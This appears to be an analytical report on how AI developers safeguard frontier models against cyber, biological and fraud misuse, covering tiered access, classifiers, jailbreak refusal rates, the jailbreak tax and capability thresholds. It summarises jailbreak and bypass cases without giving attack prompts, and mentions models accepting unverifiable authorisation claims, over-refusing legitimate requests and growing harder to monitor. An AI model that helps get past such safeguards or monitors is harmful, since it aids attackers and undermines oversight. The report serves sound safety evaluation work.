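One of these rules is looser in Fable 5.1. Anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't.

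Fable 5.1 was the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released, but the public gets roughly the cyber skills of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber skill, and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. The company therefore treats the two models as nearly identical on cyber tasks and publishes no separate scores for Fable 5.1. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a version of Firefox with known flaws, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

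Access conditions differ by domain. Life scientists apply through a verification programme, which IntuitionLabs (2026) describes as invite-only. For security work, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations had Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic planned to add the model to a similar programme "in the near future", and it invites security teams to apply on the page for the model's successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

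Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 through a product called Claude Security, without individual vetting. Anthropic instead restricts the task to scanning code for vulnerabilities and suggesting patches for a person to review.

This arrangement doesn't cover fraud. The looser safeguards Anthropic has announced for Mythos apply only to the life sciences and cybersecurity, and its cyber classifiers cover scams only when they involve malware or some other cyber element. Anthropic does have separate classifiers for some of the topics its cyber classifiers leave out.

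### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In March it extended its cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, according to ai-productivity.pages.dev's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. OpenAI says it has strengthened them with each launch since. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For Astra it worked more on the model's own refusals and on detecting misuse spread over several conversations.

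Astra's limits depend on the account. For accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, the model follows a stricter policy and refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. Ordinary users can have code reviewed and patched, but the model refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable. Vetted defenders can get this help through the Daybreak Blue programme, and a separate tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised offensive work, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

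At launch, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often two models completed cyber tasks with and without Daybreak Blue, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
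|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5 | 90 | 2.4 | 92 |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8 | 66 | 7.4 | 76.9 |

Moving from standard access to Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate for exploits by about 90 percentage points. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to the more capable Astra changed that rate by less than three points at either level of access. In red-teaming, changing the level of access made a difference of 58 to 70 points, while changing the model made a difference of at most 11. Astra did more than GPT-5.6 Sol where OpenAI allowed the work and slightly less where it didn't.

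These figures measure how much help OpenAI chooses to give, not how robust its safeguards are. Still, they show that changing a user's access can affect what a model will do for that user far more than releasing a better model can.

Daybreak Blue still limits some requests. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's intended scope. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Individual members who don't turn on OpenAI's stronger account security get standard access.

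### How OpenAI treats biology

OpenAI's biology safeguards are older than its cyber safeguards. It first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, and did the same in cyber seven months later. Both domains now use the same kind of two-stage monitoring, but access to Astra works differently. The biology programme is for organisations, and OpenAI vets both the institution and the intended use. Individuals can apply for the cyber programme but have no equivalent route in biology.

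OpenAI also reasons differently about biological and cyber threats. Like Anthropic, it assumes that making a biological weapon takes help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer getting past its safeguards. In cyber, it plans for attacks such as a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, where one success could do large-scale damage.

Until recently, OpenAI's models themselves were much worse at resisting biological jailbreaks than cyber ones. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that each model refused without classifiers.

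| Domain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

OpenAI built these prompts to defeat its earlier models, so the low figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, and the biology prompts may have been harder. But GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about one in ten severe biological attacks here, while FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for the full system, so the classifiers probably provided much of the protection.

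GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, yet its refusal rates were almost the same. Refusal rates rose sharply only with the GPT-6 family, which had new robustness training. Within that family, refusal rates for biology fall from Astra to Sol to Luna, each cheaper than the last, as one would expect if capability helped. In cyber, however, Luna did better than Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate.

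SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested how Astra handled biology requests with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed to answer 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

### Filters that customers set

Businesses that build products on a model can often adjust some filters themselves. In 2025, Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which gives developers access to its models, listed four adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each, customers could block content that had a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, or block nothing. These filters were off by default for the newer models. Google blocked certain material, such as content that endangers children, whatever the customer chose.

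Google's thresholds were based on how likely content was to be unsafe, not how severe it was. A customer who blocked only content with a high probability of being unsafe could therefore let through severe content that the classifier gave a lower probability.

Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models filtered by severity instead. In 2025 it rated requests and answers as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default it blocked those rated medium or high. Customers could change the threshold, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Both companies revise these settings, so the ones that apply to a test depend on its date.

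Adjustable filters make sense for content whose suitability depends on the audience. A publisher of crime novels needs to allow more violence than a homework app does. But neither list had a separate category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or fraud, so a customer who chose the strictest setting in every category wouldn't necessarily be better protected against those harms.

### Block, answer in part, reroute or verify

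For each domain, a provider has to decide how to handle risky requests. Blocking them is simplest and doesn't require knowing anything about the user. It makes most sense where the possible harm is extreme and few people have a good reason to ask. Even Anthropic's prohibited group contains some exceptions, because defenders regularly practise moving data out of a network or evading detection.

A model can also answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. OpenAI trains its models to do this, and it helps where most people who ask need some kind of answer, as with questions about drugs or self-harm. But it is hard to decide where the safe part ends. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific advice on injecting more safely. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose and flagged many such answers, even though they often discouraged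 drug use and a public-health worker might well have accepted them.

Rerouting requests to a weaker model, as Fable does, makes false alarms less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. But it protects people only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can't do the riskiest ones, according to Axios. Rerouting would do little against fraud, since a much weaker model can already write a convincing scam email.

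Verification suits work that is legitimate only for certain people. Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits and 100 of them are criminals. A ban turns away all 9,900 legitimate users. If vetting instead approves 95% of the legitimate users and 2% of the criminals, 9,405 legitimate users get help, and so do two criminals. That may be tolerable if each criminal could only break into a few poorly protected websites, but not if either could start an epidemic. This is a good reason to block the most dangerous help even for verified users, as OpenAI does.

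Verification also requires users to have some credential that can be checked. A security tester can show a contract and a virologist can name a laboratory, but people who write persuasive emails have no equivalent.

### Objections to selective access

The most obvious objection is that vetting can fail. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* reports that a Discord group reached a restricted Anthropic model using a contractor's access. This is a second-hand report on a personal blog, but OpenAI itself lists compromised accounts and use beyond the approved scope as risks among trusted users. Someone who stole a Daybreak Blue account would have a model that completes 92% of exploit tasks instead of 2.4%.

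Providers can't rely on the model to catch such an impostor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Providers therefore have to check identity outside the conversation and keep monitoring use after granting access. OpenAI says it still monitors users in its access programmes, requires better account security, and restricts access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries. These measures limit the damage from a mistaken approval, but OpenAI hasn't published how many mistaken approvals it has made.

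Selective access also shuts out legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also reserves a cyber model for vetted defenders, so the products generally available to businesses are less capable than the companies know their models to be.

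Both companies reply that they are widening access in stages. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. This change helps people who maintain their own code, but not independent penetration testers without approval, whose ordinary work is still blocked.

Vetting can also be too slow or too limited to meet a government's demands. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

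Another objection is that users and researchers can't see which settings apply. OpenAI can move an account to stricter limits because of its past activity, so two people may get different answers to the same question from the same model. A researcher with an ordinary account can't tell what answers a vetted or flagged user would get.

Some secrecy makes the limits harder for attackers to probe, but a provider could publish results for each level of access without revealing its detection rules. OpenAI already does this for task completion in its comparison of standard access with Daybreak Blue, and nothing obvious prevents it from doing the same for attack success rates. Anthropic tells users when Fable blocks a request and passes it to another model, so they at least know which model answered.

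### What a robustness score has to name

Even a change in the system prompt can reverse a comparison between models. Anthropic tested its models on plainly harmful requests in seven languages, once through the API without a system prompt and once with the system prompt of its consumer service, Claude.ai. Neither test used classifiers. The table shows the percentage of harmless responses.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
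|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 |

Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1 through the API but less safe on Claude.ai. Fable's share of harmful responses fell from 5.3% through the API to 0.5% on Claude.ai, with the same weights. Someone who reported only the model names could therefore accurately rank either model as safer.

The product name on a test result doesn't establish which model or safeguards were tested. In Anthropic's document, Mythos 5.1 is the version with looser safeguards for vetted users, but its cyber scores come from runs with the safeguards off. Some outside tests of Fable 5's protection didn't use Fable 5. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, two companies that Anthropic engaged, attacked Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards applied. This is a reasonable way to test the classifiers,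 but a different underlying model may refuse more or less, and what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak may differ.

Safeguards can also change over time while the model stays the same. The export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology rules. Fable 5 therefore had at least three sets of safeguards in about three months. FAR.AI presumably tested the second set in July, so its lower bound of $14,200 for biology may not apply under the August rules.

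For a score to be useful, testers therefore have to report the exact model and the date, the interface and system prompt, the reasoning level, any adjustable filters, and the account's level of access. If the system can reroute requests, they also need to record which model answered. IntuitionLabs gives scientists similar advice, because an analysis that Fable begins and another Claude model finishes may be hard to reproduce.

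In a plot of robustness against capability, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 belong at the same place on the capability axis because they have the same underlying capability. But they need separate robustness scores in cyber and biology, and a single point for both would hide a difference that Anthropic created on purpose.

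## What a weak correlation means for safety planning

Developers have to plan safeguards for models that don't exist yet, and governments have to decide what to require of them. Both jobs would be easier if they could count on more capable models to resist misuse better. The optimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier models will keep getting more capable.
2. A more capable model is harder to misuse, even if its developer adds no new safeguards.
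3. This is true in every serious harm category.
4. Resistance to misuse grows at least as fast as the harm that a successful attacker could do.
5. Therefore, safeguards will keep up with the danger without any special effort.

The weak correlation from the 2025 competition undermines premise 2. If capability alone made models much harder to misuse, GPQA scores should have predicted robustness well, but they explained only about a tenth of the variation. The premise could still be true, because the confidence interval for r extended up to 0.67 and differences between companies may have hidden a real effect.

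Premise 3 needs separate evidence for each harm, and little exists. In Pal's test, larger models resisted jailbreaks better on cybercrime and weapons-related requests, but Grok 4.5 clearly improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. No correlation, however strong, could establish premise 4, because r doesn't measure how steeply robustness rises or how much damage a more capable model could help someone do.

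### "Does not reliably follow" and "cannot follow"

The next model may well be harder to misuse than the last one, and its greater capability may be part of the reason. But greater capability doesn't reliably make a model harder to misuse, so nobody can tell from a capability score whether the new model is an improvement in this respect.

If capability and robustness have a correlation of r, knowing a model's capability multiplies the typical error in predicting its robustness by

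√(1 − r²).

At r = 0.31, using the capability score to predict robustness reduces the error by only 5%. At r = 0.67, the top of the competition's interval, it reduces the error by about a quarter. If both measures follow a bell curve, a new model one standard deviation above average in capability, ahead of about 84% of models, would still have a 37% chance of below-average robustness at r = 0.31 and an 18% chance at r = 0.67. A developer would therefore need to test the model even if the correlation were 0.67.

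A developer who builds unnecessary safeguards wastes money and blocks some legitimate requests, but one who skips safeguards because the model seems capable enough may release a dangerous model. So without strong evidence that greater capability strengthens safeguards, it makes sense to plan as if it doesn't.

The leading companies don't rely on the optimistic argument either. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as its models became more capable. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar decision, and says chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with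 progress by January. These delays seem to be more about models hacking systems on their own than about misuse by users. Still, both companies slowed capability work so that safeguards could catch up.

### Expected harm when the chance of success stays the same

A simple formula shows why robustness has to improve just to keep misuse from becoming more harmful:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success.

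Suppose a determined attacker has a 50% chance of breaking a model's safeguards, and the harm from a success is proportional to the help the model can give. Now suppose a new model can give four times as much harmful help.

| Model | Attacker's chance of success | Harm from a success | Expected harm per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| New model, equally robust | 50% | 4 | 2 |
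| New model, robust enough to offset the increase | 12.5% | 4 | 0.5 |

If an attack's chance of success stays at 50%, expected harm quadruples. The chance must fall to 12.5% to keep expected harm constant. If it fell only to 25%, a plot would show that the more capable model resists attacks better, but expected harm would still double.

A fourfold reduction is larger than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the 2025 competition. Recorded attacks carried over to the weakest model about three times as often as to the strongest.

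The required improvement is larger still if a test measures single attempts. An attacker with a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts has a 6.7% chance on each attempt. The developer has to cut that to 1.3%, a fivefold reduction, to bring the overall chance down to 12.5%.

The growth rate of harmful help is much less certain. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months. If harmful help grew in proportion to task length, it would quadruple within 16 months, but nobody has shown that it does. Help can also be worth little until a model supplies the last missing step, and then be worth a great deal. In biology, AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, compared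 with people using only the internet. Making a weapon takes much more than a feasible protocol, so this figure can't be used directly in the formula.

### What an attacker gets from a broken model

Weak models have had some accidental protection, because they tend to give poorer answers when jailbroken. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In a May 2026 Anthropic paper, Zhu and colleagues reported a tax of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, so jailbroken Haiku kept about two-thirds of its normal performance and jailbroken Opus kept about 92%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outperformed non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five science benchmarks.

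The smaller loss makes the expected-harm calculation worse. Suppose again that the new model can give four times as much help, and that the old one loses as much as Haiku when jailbroken and the new one as little as Opus. The attacker's gain then rises by a factor of

4 × 0.923 / 0.669 = 5.5,

and the chance of success has to fall from 50% to about 9%, not 12.5%. This treats scores on science questions as a measure of harmful help, which is a rough approximation.

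The averages also include many crude attacks. The most effective attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. In a test of 25 harmful biology requests, it got 92 to 100% of the exchanges past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce the model's performance any more. A developer therefore can't assume that stronger safeguards will force attackers into methods that make the model less useful.

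Some protection remains because jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance. The loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which takes a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by about 40%. Real misuse may look more like that task than like an exam. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past current classifiers.

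They recommend that developers stop counting on the loss in their safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A developer could still count on the loss for a particular model, attack and task after measuring it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring documents of this kind before frontier training continues, though OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

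### How capability thresholds create a correlation

Some company policies require stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold for a dangerous skill. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could deploy such a model only with those safeguards in place.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, is looser than before about what Anthropic must do and still covers only a few kinds of harm. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with making known kinds of weapon, and the higher one covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. The other two thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

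Anthropic says it will keep classifiers for the lower weapons threshold at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, and will extend equally strong protections to more uses for the higher threshold. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic guards Fable heavily against them. A harm without a threshold can therefore still get strong safeguards, but the policy doesn't commit the company to strengthening them as its models improve.

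OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model can reach the High or the Critical level. OpenAI defines Critical in cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early test results suggesting that Astra might reach that level as one reason for more urgent work on safeguards.

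The 2025 version also dropped manipulation as a category. OpenAI said it would address manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use, Fortune (2025) reports. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company doesn't seem to have published the new version by the start of December.

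Regulation has led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI says is for specific regulatory obligations, sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four risks. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table shows which harms have a capability threshold or risk tier in each company document.

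| Harm | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Yes |
| Fraud | No | No | No |

These rules can make robustness correlate with capability in one domain but not in another. Suppose every developer adds a biology classifier to any model that scores above 70 on a capability test, and no developer adds extra safeguards against fraud. The table gives invented results for four models.

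| Capability score | Biology attacks resisted (%) | Fraud attacks resisted (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 80 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 20 | 55 |

The correlation between safeguard strength and capability is 0.95 in biology and exactly 0 in fraud. Averaging safeguard strength across the two categories gives a correlation of 0.94, so a researcher who pooled them would conclude that more capable models are much harder to misuse in general. The biology correlation would also disappear if developers stopped applying the rule.

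Developers' safety policies are voluntary and depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Fortune reports that OpenAI would likewise consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

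Laws could make the link between capability and safeguard strength more dependable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that company frameworks have already served as a basis for rules in California, New York and the EU. But a law that copies the companies' list of harms will also leave out any harms the companies omitted.

A threshold on general capability might avoid that problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours basing the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories' perplexity scores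 are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first level, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model, so even this general threshold wouldn't necessarily improve protection against fraud.

### What evaluators should test and report

If capability doesn't predict robustness well, evaluators have to measure robustness separately for each harm. A good result in biology is weak evidence about cyber and hardly any evidence about fraud. For example, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 varies widely between domains.

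They also need to report the level of access. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten cyber challenges, with the safeguards set for different users. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the model completed none of the 50 trials with ordinary access, four with access for defenders and 34 with access for authorised attackers. These trials measured how much help each kind of user got, not how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks.

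Evaluators should repeat the tests after every release and every significant change to the safeguards. Anthropic's policy provides for a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The policy generally leaves changes in safeguards to the next report. Fable 5 had at least three sets of safeguards in about three months, so a set could be introduced and replaced between reports.

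Testing every version in full would be expensive, since five harm domains, three levels of access and two interfaces already make 30 combinations. An evaluator could rerun a fixed set of old attacks on all 30 to see whether a change had reopened an old weakness, and have experts focus on the domains where the model or its safeguards had changed. The old attacks alone would make the system look stronger than it is, because the developer has probably blocked many of them.

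Reports should give the weakest category beside the average, since an average can hide a gap that attackers could use. However, the worst of several noisy results tends to overstate the weakness. If each of five categories had a true failure rate of 10% and the evaluator tried 50 attacks in each, the highest measured rate would average about 15%. Retesting the weakest category with new attacks would show whether the weakness was real.

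The same reasoning applies across companies, since an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. FAR.AI has therefore published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand, based on defences that some developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems. Meeting it would make the easiest targets harder to break, though it wouldn't prove that a model is secure.

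### Buying time with strong safeguards

AISI accepts that safeguards can't prevent all misuse but argues that they give defenders more time. The cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so more developers can build one, and some won't protect it well. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay cheap, broad access to a dangerous capability. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious people can use it in practice.

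Defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Help Net Security reports that companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had early access to the restricted Mythos models, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. That figure doesn't show how many were repaired. If the companies repair them before attackers get similar models, the safeguards will have prevented harm even though they only delayed access to the capability.

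Open-weight models limit how long the buffer can last, because once one of them has the capability, anyone can use it without safeguards. In 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to eight months, depending on the benchmark, and considered the future trend uncertain.

A weakly guarded closed model can end the buffer even sooner. Suppose the leading company reaches a dangerous capability in January, a rival with poor safeguards reaches it in April, and an open-weight model follows in August. The leader's safeguards then give defenders three months to prepare instead of seven, or no time if the leader doesn't guard that domain. Several months may be enough to repair important software, but probably not to develop a vaccine.

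### Using capable models to improve safeguards

Capability may also help indirectly, because developers can use their best models to test and monitor the others. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It declared this goal met in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing the system's results with the participants' on its biological weapons classifiers. Such a system could make the repeated tests described above much cheaper.

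This is a good reason to expect better safeguards, but only in the harm categories a developer works on. Anthropic's goal covers chemical and biological weapons, so success there doesn't improve protection against fraud. Monitoring also takes computing power. The Next Web reports that a new monitoring system OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20%. That system monitors the model during training, so monitoring users may take more or less.

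According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. This finding concerns the models' own behaviour, and detecting a user's harmful request may be easier. But attackers can also use capable models, including open-weight ones, to search for jailbreaks. Whether defenders gain an advantage will depend on how their tools compare with the attackers' and how quickly they fix the vulnerabilities they find. Monitoring and fixes don't help when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

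### When unequal protection is justified

Uneven safeguards may be justified. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than a successful scam, so it may be right to accept more cost and over-refusal in biology. But frequency also matters, and fraud is much more common.

Suppose ten people a year seek a model's help with a biological weapon, 1% of them succeed, and each success causes 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 units a year. If 100,000 people a year seek help with fraud, half succeed, and each success causes 0.1 units of harm, the expected harm is 5,000 units a year. A new safeguard that halved the chance of success would prevent 500 units of harm a year in biology and 2,500 in fraud, so the money seems better spent on fraud.

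The availability of other models can reverse that answer. If 90% of the fraudsters could get equally good help elsewhere, the fraud safeguard would save only 250 units. Biology would then be the better choice, as long as the people seeking biological help couldn't get it elsewhere. A safeguard is most useful where attackers can't easily get the same harmful help from another model, which at present favours safeguards on biology and advanced cyber work in leading models.

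When cheaper and open-weight models catch up, safeguards on the leading model's older biological skills will prevent less harm, and the developer should concentrate on the dangerous help that only its model still offers. A ranking of harms that was sensible in 2025 could therefore be wrong two years later, even if the harms are just as severe.

For scams, there may never be much of a buffer. AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views, but that specialised training increased persuasiveness more than size did. Smaller open models with that training could rival larger and more expensive ones. If the same is true of fraud, even excellent safeguards on the leading models would stop few scams. Much of the protection would then have to come from outside the models, such as from banks checking unusual payments.
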